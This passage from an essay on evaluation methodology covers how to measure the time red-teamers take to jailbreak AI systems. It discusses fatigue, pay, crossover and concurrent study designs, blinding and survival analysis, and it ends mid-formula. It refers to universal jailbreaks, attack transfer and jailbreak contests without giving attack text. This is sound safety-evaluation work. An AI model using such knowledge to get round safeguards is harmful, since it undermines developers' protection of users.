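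Results are less consistent for longer and more varied work. In *Test length and cognitive fatigue* (2009), people felt more tired as a test went on, but average scores were higher in the longer versions than in the short one. *Investigating the Effects of Exam Length on Performance and Cognitive Fatigue* compared the two halves of three 100-question university exams, which took students about two hours. Scores were the same in both halves of two exams and rose from 74% to 79% in the third. Warming up may have offset any tiredness, or the later questions may have been easier.

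The effect of the time of day also seems small. *Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests* (2016), which used data on all children in Danish public schools, found that scores fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation for each hour later in the day that a test was taken. At that rate, scores would be about 5% of a standard deviation lower on a test taken six hours later.

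Red-teaming resembles both kinds of task. Reading hundreds of near-identical refusals to find the one that differs takes sustained attention, and people probably get worse at it quickly. Planning a new attack is more like an exam, where people can feel tired and still do well.

### Whether pay and breaks help

Pay can have a large effect on performance. The paid participants in the photograph experiments were more accurate than unpaid participants in an earlier study by the same team, by about 0.7 to 1.2 standard deviations (my calculation from the published statistics). But in the earlier study, accuracy fell at about the same rate with and without rewards. Esterman and colleagues reduced the decline only when participants could lose the whole $18 on a single picture that might appear at any time. Even then, the benefit was clearest when people did this version second.

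Much less is known about who responds most to pay. *Age differences in motivation drive performance* notes that earlier experiments with rewards on a similar attention task tested only young students. Professional red-teamers who already work hard probably have less room to improve than students with nothing at stake, but these studies don't test that.

Higher pay may not offset fatigue either. Gergelyfi, Jacob and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociation between mental fatigue and motivational state during prolonged mental activity*, had 18 people solve Sudoku puzzles for two hours. Before, between and after the puzzle sessions, participants took a memory test for low, medium or high rewards. Their scores fell over the experiment, and higher rewards did not make up for the decline. Rewards strongly affected their simple reaction times but fatigue did not, which suggests that the two affect performance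 in different ways.

An earlier experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues found that a reward restored performance after two hours. Gergelyfi and colleagues object that participants were offered the reward only once they were tired. Suppose a reward adds ten points whenever it is offered and fatigue removes ten. Someone who scores 70 when fresh and unrewarded will score 80 when fresh and rewarded, and 70 when tired and rewarded. Fatigue still lowers the rewarded score by ten points, but comparing only the two scores of 70 makes the reward seem to have cured it. A developer who raises the bonus between two rounds of red-teaming creates the same problem.

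Short breaks make people feel better more reliably than they improve performance. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined 22 samples with 2,335 people. Breaks of up to ten minutes reduced fatigue by 0.35 standard deviations, but the 0.16 gain in performance was not statistically significant. Performance improved more after longer breaks, and the researchers suggest that people may need more than ten minutes to recover from very draining tasks. In *Persistence of Mental Fatigue on Motor Control*, people still felt more tired 20 minutes after a 32-minute task than they had at its start, although their performance had not declined during the task.

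Spacing work over days may help too. NBER's *"Cognitive Fatigue" and Task Performance* (2013) describes Fillmore and Pope's research on American school students who took two Advanced Placement exams in the same year. A gap of ten days between the exams instead of one raised the probability of passing both by 8%. Students could also use the extra days to study, so rest may not explain the whole gain. Red-teamers likewise keep thinking about a target between sessions.

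### Fatigue in real hacking operations

The best measurements of fatigue in security work come from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)*, Dykstra and Paul collected 361 surveys from 126 operators at four sites. Operators rated their fatigue and frustration before and after an operation, which lasted 5.1 hours on average. Afterwards they also completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire whose topics include mental demand, effort and frustration.

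Paul and Dykstra's *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations* reports that fatigue rose by 16% and frustration by 12%. The averages show that these percentages are shares of the 20-point scale. Fatigue rose from 6.19 to 9.47, 53% above its starting level, and frustration rose from 6.57 to 9.02, 37% above. Longer operations were more tiring, and the paper reports that fatigue and frustration began to compound after five hours.

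Operators' ratings of their own success were almost unrelated to the length of the operation. Paul and Dykstra's conclusion that operators always manage to perform may be too optimistic. The study did not measure performance objectively, and people in a workplace where "failure is not an option" may hesitate to report doing badly. It also had no comparison group, so an ordinary working day could have caused some of the increase in fatigue.

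A seven-hour attack is longer than most of these operations, and a 10-minute one is much shorter. If fatigue slows attackers after about five hours, it will lengthen times on strong systems more than on weak ones. Real attackers get tired too, but they can stop and continue the next day, so a red team that has to finish in one sitting may take more working hours than they would.

### Tedious work and abandoned searches

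Penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in clients' systems, also describe slow or dull work. Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve security professionals for *Understanding Hackers' Work*. Several found it tedious to test the interfaces through which programs exchange data, because the documentation was often poor and testers had to work out which operations to call, in what order and with what input. Testers of industrial systems often have to reconstruct an undocumented communication protocol, and they frequently abandon this work because the time allotted for the test runs out. The recorded time is then censored, and an evaluator who drops such times will average mostly the easier approaches.

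A stronger target can also drive people away. Web testers told Happe and Cito that a once-common type of attack now rarely works because modern software prevents it by default, and several had considered changing specialism as a result. If the most experienced red-teamers leave for more interesting targets, those who remain may take longer, which makes the new system look stronger than it is.

### The strain of attacking AI models

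The most detailed workload ratings for AI red-teaming come from a single 45-minute session. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities to get chatbots to produce stereotypes about people like themselves. Participants made an average of 4.1 attempts, of which 2.6 succeeded. On ten-point scales, they rated effort at 8.40, mental demand at 7.00 and frustration at 5.75.

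The NSA operators rated their effort at 10 out of 20, although their operations were about seven times as long. The Korean participants were mostly new to the task, and different groups may use the scales differently, so this difference doesn't establish that red-teaming a chatbot is harder than hacking a network. Ratings are more useful for comparing the same people across sessions.

Distress rose by about 1.1 standard deviations during the session, but 14 of the 20 participants said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. Only one asked to finish early, by 10 minutes. High effort and distress therefore don't necessarily mean that people have lost motivation. Many participants also struggled until their first success and then improved quickly, so a shorter limit might have stopped them just as they started to improve.

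Strain can also build up over weeks. *AURA* (2024) surveyed 67 people who worked with harmful content, nine of them red-teamers. The red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on such content, and 1.5 hours at a stretch. Across the whole group, people who spent more hours on it tended to sleep worse. *AURA* also found that the better someone was at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about making it produce harmful output. If so, the most successful attackers may be the most likely to need a break or leave.

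*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming carries risks beyond those of reviewing harmful content, because red-teamers act as someone malicious and help create the content. The paper compares red-teaming to an experiment in which people showed signs of stress when told to give electric shocks to a virtual character, even though they knew the character wasn't real. The comparison is plausible, but the paper contains no new data on red-teamers.

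Other groups report much less strain. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes two pilots in which 120 people tried to make a chatbot break its rules. None said the task was worse for their well-being than similar tasks without harmful language, mostly because they didn't think they had seen any harmful language. In another task, 13 of 209 people (6%) reported a worse effect, compared with 62% in an earlier study of toxic text. Pendse and colleagues also cite positive feelings among red-teamers at Anthropic, but the survey in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) asked about reviewing attacks, not making them.

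Strain therefore seems to depend on what the target produces. A weak old system may expose red-teamers to more disturbing answers, while a strong new one may mostly frustrate them. The type of request matters too. Anthropic sensibly encouraged its 2022 red team to attempt only attacks within their personal risk tolerance. But if people avoid the most disturbing requests, a model may look stronger on those requests because fewer people tried them.

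### Bonuses, equity and dismissal

In their example safety case, Clymer and colleagues try to keep red-teamers motivated. Contractors receive a flat wage and a bonus for increasing the estimated risk, while participants in a public bounty programme are paid only for the requests they get answered. Contractors should own no equity in the developer. The developer also removes contractors who do much worse than the others, to keep the rest "on their toes".

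The advice on equity also holds for comparisons. An employee who wants the new system released has a reason to go easy on it, but not on the old one. Using the same employee for both tests does not remove this bias. Hiding which system the employee is attacking would help, as long as they can't guess.

The same bonus is worth less per hour on a harder system. If red-teamers earn $1,000 per break, they make $100 an hour on a target that takes 10 hours and $50 an hour on one that takes 20, so they may give up on the second sooner. Adding a flat wage of $100 an hour raises these figures to $200 and $150, which narrows the gap from a factor of 2 to 1.3. Doubling the bonus on the harder system would remove the gap but could reveal which version people were attacking.

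The threat of dismissal might sustain effort. The photograph experiment slightly supports this, since the threat of a large loss helped people stay attentive, but it lasted minutes and nobody's job was at stake. Contractors who fear dismissal might also stop sharing discoveries with colleagues, or stick to dependable tricks instead of spending a week on an idea that could fail.

Dismissal causes a bigger problem for comparisons by changing the team. Suppose five contractors typically take 4, 5, 6, 8 and 20 hours to break the old system, an average of 8.6 hours. The developer removes the slowest, and the other four would average 5.75 hours on the same system. A new defence then doubles everyone's time, so they average 11.5 hours. The developer compares 11.5 with 8.6 and reports a 1.3-fold improvement instead of a twofold one. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to the slowest person,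 would still show only a 1.5-fold improvement.

Comparing only the people who stayed fixes this problem but can introduce the opposite one. Suppose ten equally skilled contractors each attack a target once, with a constant break rate and an average time of 8 hours. By chance alone, the slowest will take about 23 hours on average, and the other nine will average 6.3. If the developer dismisses the slowest, the other nine will average 8 hours in the next round, because their faster times were luck. The unchanged target will then seem 1.3 times as hard to break as before.

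Both errors can occur at once, since slow times usually reflect a mix of low skill and bad luck. To avoid them, a developer can use practice targets to choose the team before the first timed test, then keep the team unchanged until the second test is over. If someone has to be dropped between the tests, the developer should base that decision on work other than the first test and compare times only for the people who took part in both.

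Dismissing slow contractors is still reasonable advice for the safety case, because keeping them would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. A developer who needs both a risk estimate and a comparison over time could keep a stable team for the comparison and replace people freely in a separate team for the risk estimate.

### Practical controls

Sessions should be the same length for both versions. Three or four hours would end before the NSA operators' fatigue began to compound, and would give people more time than the 45 minutes that most of the Korean participants found too short. Breaks should come at the same points in each session, and a demanding session probably needs a break of half an hour or more. When an attack takes several days, the gaps between sessions should also match, because people can think about the target overnight.

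Within a day, the order of the versions should be random. If people are 20% slower in the afternoon, a developer who always tests the old version in the morning and the new one in the afternoon will measure a true doubling of attack time as a 2.4-fold increase. Having half the team work in each order cancels this error, just as it cancels the effect of practice in a crossover design. When a single attack fills the day, the evaluator can randomise whole days instead, as Redwood Research did with its classifiers.

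Pay should follow the same formula for both versions, with enough of it guaranteed that people keep working when a successful attack looks unlikely. Fixed hours also help, because nobody can earn more by abandoning the harder version.

Evaluators should log both active time and total session time. If red-teamers are idle for 10% of the session on the old version and 40% on the new one, boredom may explain part of the difference in total time. But they may also be thinking away from the keyboard, so evaluators shouldn't simply subtract the idle minutes. Recording why each person stopped would let evaluators distinguish someone who ran out of time from someone who ran out of ideas or patience.

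Short ratings take little effort to collect. NSA's *Cyber Operations Stress Survey* fits on two sides of a sheet, one for before the operation and one for after. The ratings from before the operation matter because people may arrive tired or annoyed for reasons unrelated to the target. The NSA researchers also asked when operators had come into the office and when they had last had a day off, which would help detect exhaustion built up over weeks.

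Evaluators should use the ratings to check whether conditions were similar, not to correct the times. If average fatigue at the start of a session is 6 out of 20 for the old version and 10 for the new one, the comparison is suspect, but nobody knows how many minutes the extra four points add to an attack. Ratings made after a session are even harder to use, because someone who has just broken the target will probably feel less frustrated than someone who has failed all day.

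## Study designs for comparing a system before and after a change

Matching sessions and pay across versions removes some distortions, but not those caused by practice, team turnover or attacks published between rounds. To control for these, an evaluator has to choose who attacks which system and when. The table compares five ways to do this.

| Design | What it controls | What it costs | What it leaves open |
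|---|---|---|---|
| One team, before and after | General skill | Least: one team and one system at a time | Practice, new tools, knowledge of the old system |
| Fresh attackers each round | Attacks saved from the old system | New recruits every round | Differences in skill, attacks published in between |
| Old and new systems attacked concurrently by randomised groups | Changes over time, and skill on average | More attackers, and a working copy of the old system | Chance differences between groups |
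| Crossover | Skill, and practice if it helps equally in both orders | Two attacks per person, and a working copy of the old system | Carryover |
| Repeated rounds with an anchor target | Changes in the attackers between rounds | Extra hours on an unchanged system | Memory of the anchor, attacks published against it |

### The same team, fresh attackers or both systems at once

Testing the same team before and after a change is cheap and removes most differences in skill, but it doesn't separate the effect of the defence from the effect of practice.

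Fresh attackers in the second round have no saved attacks on the old system, but differences in skill between the two teams no longer cancel. Suppose one standard deviation in attackers' typical times is a factor of two, as in the earlier example. Two teams of five from the same pool would then differ in average speed by a factor of 1.5 or more about a third of the time, even without any luck in the attacks themselves. Fresh recruits may also have read material published between the two rounds.

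An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by running the old system again as a concurrent control. The evaluator randomly assigns each attacker to one of the two systems, and both groups work during the same weeks. If somebody publishes a jailbreak halfway through, both groups can use it. Nobody attacks both systems, so practice on one can't affect how long an attacker takes on the other.

The groups can still differ in skill by chance. To reduce this, the evaluator can rank people by their times on practice targets, pair neighbours in the ranking and randomly assign one member of each pair to each group. If break rates are constant and skill varies as above, pairing people on five practice attacks removes only about a seventh of the variance in the result, because most of that variance comes from luck.

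The groups also have to work separately. Vegas, Apa and Juristo warn in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* that participants may discuss their material with each other between sessions. If someone attacking the new system shares a jailbreak that also works on the old one, others will break the old system much faster, and the new defence will look stronger than it is. When attackers normally work in teams, the evaluator can randomise whole teams, though this gives less precise results for the same number of people. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (2025), a guideline for medical trials that randomise groups, notes that a crossover design can recover most of the lost precision.

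### How a crossover separates the defence from practice

In a crossover, half of the attackers start with the old system and half with the new one, and then they swap. Suppose a newcomer needs 20 minutes to break the old system and 40 to break the new one, and practice on either system cuts the time needed to break the other by 30%.

| Group | First period | Second period | Second time ÷ first time |
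|---|---|---|---|
| Old then new | 20 minutes | 28 minutes | 1.4 |
| New then old | 40 minutes | 14 minutes | 0.35 |

If *D* is the effect of the defence and *P* the effect of practice, the ratio is *D* × *P* for the first group and *P* ÷ *D* for the other. Dividing one ratio by the other leaves *D*², and multiplying them leaves *P*²:

*D* = √(1.4 ÷ 0.35) = 2

*P* = √(1.4 × 0.35) = 0.7

The new system is therefore twice as hard to break, and practice cuts times by 30%.

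The analysis has to take the order into account. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) reviewed 67 crossover experiments and found that some researchers assumed the design alone had dealt with practice. Varying the order stops practice from biasing the average, but practice still affects every result. In the example, the new system takes 1.4 times as long as the old one in one group and 2.9 times as long in the other. An analysis that ignores the order treats this gap as random noise and makes the result look less certain than it is.

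Groups of unequal size cause a further error. If four people start with the old system and three with the new, averaging all seven log ratios of new to old time gives a defence effect of 1.9. Averaging within each order first, and then averaging the two results, gives the correct figure of 2.

### When practice on one system helps more

Now suppose that practice on the new system helps more than practice on the old one, an effect called carryover. The group that started on the new system then breaks the old one in 10 minutes instead of 14. Its ratio falls from 0.35 to 0.25, and the estimated defence effect rises to √(1.4 ÷ 0.25) = 2.37, although the defence is no stronger. The first-period times of 20 and 40 minutes still give exactly 2, because nobody had practised on the other system yet.

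A jailbreak that works on both systems can cause a much larger error. The table assumes that reusing one takes a minute.

| What carries over | Old then new | New then old | Crossover estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal practice effects | 20, then 28 | 40, then 14 | 2.0 |
| More practice from the new system | 20, then 28 | 40, then 10 | 2.37 |
| Jailbreaks for the new system also break the old | 20, then 28 | 40, then 1 | 7.5 |
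| Jailbreaks work in both directions | 20, then 1 | 40, then 1 | 1.4 |

The third row is probably closest to a typical comparison between an old system and its successor. Developers train new systems to resist attacks that beat the old ones, so old attacks often fail on the new system, while attacks that beat the new system usually work on the old one too. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that attacks on robust models in its contest tended to work on weaker ones, and the same pattern appeared with Redwood's classifiers. Attacks on weaker models can fail to transfer to stronger ones. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 successful attacks on Qwen, a family of models with public weights, and none worked on any of the closed models in their contest. A developer who uses a crossover is therefore likely to overestimate the improvement.

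Discouragement can carry over too. Vegas and colleagues discuss an experiment in which programmers used a familiar language and an unfamiliar one. Those who started with the unfamiliar language might have got stuck and begun the second task in a worse mood. A red-teamer who has failed on the new system all day may put less effort into the old one, which would lengthen times on the old system and make the new system's defence look weaker.

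### What medicine and software engineering advise

Medical researchers have used crossovers for decades. Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, recommend the design for stable, long-term conditions and for treatments whose effects wear off. They consider it inappropriate when a treatment can cure the patient. In a fertility trial, for example, a woman who becomes pregnant during the first period can't take part in the second. Red teaming has a similar problem, because someone who finds a universal jailbreak in the first period still knows it in the second.

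Medical trials usually include a washout, a gap long enough for the first treatment to wear off. Vegas and colleagues argue that this doesn't work in software engineering, because people can't unlearn a technique. Only three of the 67 experiments that Frattini and colleagues reviewed had a washout. It lasted 30 minutes in one, a day in another, and an unreported time in the third.

An older recommendation was to test for carryover and, if the result was positive, to use only the first-period times. Dwan and colleagues advise against this because it gives biased results. The procedure uses the first-period comparison most often when the groups are unequal, which is when that comparison is least reliable. Suppose the better attackers happen to start with the old system. Their times are shorter in both periods, so the test may be positive because of their skill rather than carryover. The evaluator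 then uses only the first-period times, in which the better attackers faced only the old system, and overestimates the defence.

Dwan and colleagues say researchers must assume carryover is negligible and justify the assumption, and recommend reporting results separately for each period. Vegas and colleagues offer three options to researchers who suspect carryover: use separate groups, build carryover into the design and analysis, or leave it out of the analysis and discuss the threat thoroughly. They don't think software engineers should follow the medical statisticians who suggest ignoring it, because medicine has much more experience of when it occurs. They cite an analysis of 324 crossovers in which a test with a 10% false-alarm rate found carryover in 37 cases on one outcome and 34 on another. About 32 false alarms would be expected if there were no carryover, so there may have been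 none.

The medical evidence is not very reassuring for red-teaming, because transferable attacks make carryover likely. In most comparisons of related AI systems, the evaluator should decide before the test to treat the first-period result as the main one. The second-period times are still useful because they show how quickly someone who has broken one version can break the other.

Researchers can also add groups that face the same system twice. Vegas and colleagues explain that these groups help separate learning from the effect of a treatment. A red-teamer who attacks the same model twice would reuse the first jailbreak, so the evaluator would have to require a different attack the second time.

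### How much precision a crossover adds

A crossover is most useful when people who do well on one system also do well on the other. Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments*, analysed 35 software engineering experiments and estimated the correlation between a person's two results at only 0.2 to 0.3. They suggest participants may have had too little training for differences in skill to show. Most of the data came from the researchers' own experiments, so other experiments may differ.

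Luck alone could produce a low correlation between two times-to-break from the same attacker. If each attacker has a constant break rate and typical times vary by a factor of two between attackers, the logs of the two times correlate at about 0.23.

Such a low correlation makes the crossover's saving modest. Suppose a system takes seven hours to break and its successor takes 14. Ten people attacking both would need 210 hours, or about $29,000 at the rate Zhang and colleagues paid. Twenty people split evenly between the systems would need the same number of hours and cost the same. The crossover would reduce the variance of the result by only about a quarter, which seems too little to justify the risk of carryover. It is easier to justify when the evaluator can't find 20 suitable people.

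### Carrying an anchor from one year to the next

Suppose last year's attackers needed 60 minutes to break the old model. This year's attackers need 180 minutes to break the new model, while a comparable group needs 30 to break the old one. The new model therefore takes 180 ÷ 30 = 6 times as long to break as the old one. Comparing this year's 180 minutes with last year's 60 would show only a threefold gain, because attackers have become twice as fast since then.

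The sixfold figure comes entirely from this year's times, so it is a concurrent comparison. Last year's time shows how much the attackers have changed. If the old model is no longer available, the evaluator can link the two years through another unchanged system, as exam boards do with common questions.

Remembering an attack on the anchor from last year would exaggerate the gain. Using new people of similar skill would avoid this. If the same team has to return, the evaluator can use two anchors with different weaknesses. Half the team attacks anchor A and the other half attacks anchor B in the first year, and they swap the next year so that nobody faces a familiar anchor. Comparing the average log times for the two years cancels the differences between the halves and between the anchors. This design fails if the same jailbreak works on both anchors.

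A developer can keep its own old models to use as anchors, but an outside evaluator may lose access to an anchor when its provider withdraws it. A model with public weights remains available, although attackers can practise on it at home. The anchor must also be hard enough to break, because if attackers broke it in two minutes last year, there is little room to measure how much faster they have become. Keeping it unchanged means preserving the whole system, including its classifiers, hidden instructions and settings.

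Attacks published since the first round make the old model easier to break. Suppose a new public jailbreak breaks the old model in 10 minutes but fails on the new one, so the measured gain rises from 6 to 18. The larger figure applies to people who can look up the attack, and the smaller one to people who have to find their own. An evaluator can report both by first running all known public attacks against both models, then timing the search for a new attack with the public ones barred.

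Dziemian and colleagues plan to run their contest quarterly, with new scenarios and the latest models each time, to keep it relevant as attacks and defences change. But if everything changes between rounds and the success rate falls, nobody could tell whether the models improved, the scenarios became harder or better players stayed away. Keeping one old model and a few unpublished scenarios would give the rounds a common basis for comparison.

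### Blinding

Attackers shouldn't know which version they are attacking. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participant different random names for the versions, which also makes it harder for participants to compare notes about a particular version.

Attackers may still guess which version they have from the speed of its answers or the wording of its refusals. The evaluator can add a delay to the faster system and replace both systems' refusals with one standard message, as long as the original wording isn't part of the defence. Attackers can then record which version they think they have. If 18 out of 24 are right, the blinding has probably failed, because random guessing would get at least 18 right only about 1% of the time. The best time to ask is early in the test, since attackers who are struggling later on may guess that they have the new system only because it is hard to break.

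The graders who decide whether an attack meets the success criterion should also not know which version was attacked. Some breaks are borderline, and a grader who expects the new system to be stronger may judge them differently depending on the version.

### Warm-up, matched tasks and instructions

Kitchenham and colleagues advise researchers to give participants several practice sessions, track their results and start the formal test only when the correlations between sessions stabilise. Estimating a correlation takes many people, so a small red team could instead check whether its times have levelled off.

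In a crossover, the evaluator can also prepare two sets of requests, X and Y, so that nobody sees the same request twice. Four groups are needed:

| Group | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old system, set X | New system, set Y |
| 2 | New system, set X | Old system, set Y |
| 3 | Old system, set Y | New system, set X |
| 4 | New system, set Y | Old system, set X |

If one set of tasks is harder, the difference affects both systems equally. The obfuscation experiments used the same arrangement with two programs. Matched requests still let people reuse a universal jailbreak, unlike the matched networks built by Guarino and colleagues.

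Each added factor multiplies the number of groups, so two versions, two request sets and two tools make eight combinations. *Addressing combinatorial experiments and scarcity of subjects* (Massacci, Papotti and Paramitha, 2024) discusses orthogonal designs, which balance each factor against the others, for security experiments with few participants. Four well-chosen combinations are enough to estimate the three separate effects, but only if the factors don't interact. If a tool helps more against the old system than the new one, for example, the estimates from the four combinations can be wrong.

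Everyone should receive the same instructions in every round. In simulations with AI attackers, Feffer and colleagues found that explicit definitions of harm were associated with fewer successful attacks, and that medium-length instructions did worse than short or long ones.

### Reserved attackers and preregistration

An attacker can be new to a system only once, so evaluators should plan when to use each person. They can reserve skilled attackers who have never worked on the developer's systems and use them for the main comparison. Afterwards, these attackers can join the regular red team, where knowing the system is an advantage. A pool of 60 reserved attackers would last five releases if the comparison for each release used 12.

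Preregistration means recording the plan in a dated document before the test begins. The plan should include the success criterion, time limit, rules about known attacks and technical faults, reasons for excluding people and main analysis. A developer who chooses the analysis after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the most flattering figure. In the carryover example, in which the last time was 10 minutes, a developer could use the same four times to report that the new system is 1.4 times as hard (the old-then-new group), 2 times (first-period times), 2.37 times (the crossover estimate) or 4 times (the new-then-old group).

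### If real attackers learn, why remove learning?

Whether to remove learning from a test depends on the question the test is meant to answer, even though real attackers learn too. The anchor example has separate answers to four such questions.

| Question | Times to compare | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much stronger is the new defence? | Old and new models this year | 6 times |
| How much faster have attackers become? | Old model last year and this year | 2 times |
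| How much longer does a break take than a year ago? | Old model last year, new model this year | 3 times |
| How long does a break take now? | New model this year | 180 minutes |

The threefold figure is a sensible answer to the third question and is wrong only as a measure of the defence. A developer needs the answer to the first question to decide whether a new classifier is worth its cost, and the answer to the last to decide whether the model is safe to release.

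The result from testing one team before and after a change applies to attackers who have followed the developer's systems as closely as that team has. Testing fresh attackers comes closer to answering the third question, if they represent the people who might attack in each year. Concurrent groups and crossovers without carryover answer the first and last questions, but they need an anchor to show how attackers have changed over time.

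### A protocol for a small expert team

For a team of about eight experts, a crossover with the first period as the main result is a reasonable compromise:

1. Register the plan, including the main analysis, before anyone attacks either system.
2. Run all public attacks and all the team's saved attacks against both systems. Report which ones work, then bar them from the timed test on both. A grader who doesn't know the version decides whether an attack is new.
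3. Have everyone practise on several unrelated targets, and pair people with similar times.
4. Within each pair, randomly choose who starts with the old system and who starts with the new one. Hide the versions, and keep the two groups from sharing attacks until the test is over.
5. Swap the systems for the second period. Afterwards, replay every first-period attack on the other system to see how much could have carried over.
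6. Report the first-period ratio as the main result, with the crossover estimate and all four average times beside it.
7. Keep a working copy of the old system, and reserve at least two experts who have attacked neither version for the next round.

With four people in each group and constant break rates, chance alone can change the first-period ratio by a factor of about four in either direction, so a team this small can detect only very large improvements. The team can get more information by repeating the comparison on categories of request that have separate safeguards, such as biology and hacking, with a new random order each time. This helps only if a jailbreak for one category doesn't work on the next. Doctors use a similar approach in N-of-1 trials, which *CONSORT extension for reporting N-of-1 trials (CENT) 2015* (2015) describes as repeated crossovers in a single patient.

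### A protocol for a large pool

When enough people are available, the evaluator can avoid carryover altogether by having each person attack only one system:

1. Register the plan, and give everyone the same instructions, tools, time limit and pay formula.
2. Give everyone a short practice attack on an unrelated target, and use the times to balance the groups.
3. Randomly assign each person to the old or new system, under a code name. If people work in teams, assign whole teams.
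4. Measure working time from each person's first attempt, and don't let anyone switch systems during the timed test.
5. Include everyone who was assigned, whether they succeeded, ran out of time or gave up. Dropping the failures would bring back the problems of stopping rules and self-selection.
6. Keep the old system as an anchor for the next round, and reserve part of the pool to attack it. With 300 people, 100 could attack the old system, 100 the new one, and 100 could wait for the next round.
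7. Once the timed test is over, open both systems to everyone and pay for any new attacks. This gives the developer the main benefit of a contest, a wide search for unexpected weaknesses, without affecting the comparison.

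## Analysing break times when many attackers never succeed

When an evaluator includes everyone who was assigned to a target, many of the break times are censored. Against a strong system, censored times can be the majority, and the average then depends mostly on how the evaluator treats them.

### Ten attackers and four breaks

Suppose ten people attack a system for up to ten hours each. Four succeed, after 2, 3, 5 and 8 hours, and the other six stop at ten hours without succeeding.

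| Method | Average time-to-break |
|---|---|
| Average the four successes | 4.5 hours |
| Count the six failures as breaks at ten hours | 7.8 hours |
| Divide all 78 hours by the four breaks | 19.5 hours |

If attackers broke the system at a constant rate, taking 4.5 hours on average, about nine in ten would succeed within ten hours, which is hard to reconcile with six failures. The second method also underestimates the average, because all six would have needed longer than ten hours. With an average of 19.5 hours, four in ten would succeed within ten hours, which matches the observed result.

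The 19.5-hour estimate assumes that the break rate is constant and the same for everyone, so ten hours of one person's work count the same as one hour each from ten people. With only four breaks, the estimate's exact 95% Poisson interval runs from 7.6 to 72 hours.

### When people quit because they are failing

The calculation also assumes that attackers who stop would have been as likely to succeed in the next hour as those who continue. This is reasonable when the evaluator's time limit stops everyone, or when someone leaves for an unrelated reason, such as a dentist's appointment, but it is wrong when people leave because they have run out of ideas.

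If the six unsuccessful attackers get stuck and quit after three hours instead of ten, the total falls to 36 hours and the estimate to 36/4 = 9 hours, even though the system is as strong as before. If unsuccessful attackers stayed the full ten hours on an old system but quit after three on an equally strong new one, the new system would look less than half as hard to break.

An evaluator can calculate how much the quitters' unknown outcomes might change the average, although no formula can recover those outcomes. If all six would have succeeded the moment after they quit, the average is 36/10 = 3.6 hours. If none would have succeeded by hour ten, it is 19.5 hours again. When the conclusion depends on where in this range the average falls, the evaluator needs to pay people to stay until the limit.

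### One break in 3,700 hours

Anthropic's public demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. The estimate depends on whether the method Anthropic judged borderline and the other two complete successes also count as breaks.

| What counts | Breaks | Hours per break | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak | 1 | 3,700 | 660 to 146,000 |
| Universal or borderline | 2 | 1,850 | 510 to 15,300 |
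| All eight levels passed | 4 | 925 | 360 to 3,400 |

The top interval spans a factor of 220. Even so, it understates the uncertainty, because it treats the 3,700 hours as exact and assumes the grader made no mistakes. Anthropic's automatic grader refused to grade about 10% of submissions on one question, and the company later regraded the work of two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth. With so few breaks, one changed grade can move the estimate a lot.

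When nobody succeeds, the data give only a lower limit on the average time to a break. A rule of thumb is to divide the total hours by three, which gives the shortest average compatible with no breaks at 95% confidence. Anthropic's earlier bounty programme had no universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours, so its average was probably at least 1,600 hours. Sharma and colleagues' lowest estimate of the total is 3,242 hours, which reduces the limit to about 1,100.

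Comparisons between systems are even less certain, because both rates are estimates. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the system that judges questions and answers together had about half as many high-risk findings per query as the one with separate classifiers. But with only 2 findings against 13, the exact 95% interval for that ratio runs from about a nineteenth to about two, even assuming every finding was independent. The two systems also protected different Claude models, though the researchers don't think this made much difference.

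With five breaks on each of two systems, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of roughly 3.5 in either direction. With twenty on each, the factor falls to about 1.9, and with fifty, to about 1.5. Ziegler and colleagues obtained an interval of 1.5 to 3.5 for their classifiers when contractors worked by hand, which is about as wide as 43 independent breaks on each would give.

Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to get more information from rare jailbreaks. When one red-teamer finds a jailbreak, the developer makes several variations of it and gives them to other red-teamers, to see how long each keeps working as the developer patches the system. This makes the estimate of how well patching works more precise. It doesn't improve the estimate of how long it takes to find a first jailbreak, because the variations all come from a single discovery.

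### Survival curves and the Cox model

An evaluator can avoid assuming a constant break rate by plotting a survival curve, which shows the share of attackers who have not succeeded by each time. For the ten attackers, the curve starts at 100%, drops to 90% at two hours, 80% at three, 70% at five and 60% at eight, and stays there until ten. The median break time is the time at which the curve reaches 50%. This curve has not reached 50% by ten hours, so the evaluator should report a median of more than ten hours.

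The curve can also include people who leave early, who count in full until they leave and not at all afterwards. If one of the six had left at four hours, seven people would still have been working when the next break came at five hours. The curve would then fall by a seventh, from 80% to 69%.

The area under the curve up to the time limit is called the restricted mean. Here it is 7.8 hours, the average time the system held out within the ten-hour limit. *Helpful to a Fault* uses the area above the curve to summarise how early automated attackers find jailbreaks, counting strategies tried instead of hours. That area is useful for comparing two systems that attackers eventually break equally often but at different speeds.

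A restricted mean understates large improvements, however. If the break rate is constant and the average time-to-break doubles from 19.5 to 39 hours, the restricted mean at ten hours rises only from 7.8 to 8.8. A developer who used the restricted mean to estimate average time-to-break would report a 13% gain instead of a 100% gain.

*Fast Response or Silence* (2026), a study of how AI agents reply to each other on a social network, describes survival methods as the standard foundation for analysing censored times. The study separates whether a reply comes at all from how quickly it comes when it does. The same split is useful for analysing attacks because, in the obfuscation experiments, renaming halved one group's success rate but barely changed the average time of those who succeeded.

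To compare two systems, statisticians often use a model that David Cox published in 1972:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) · e^(*βx*)

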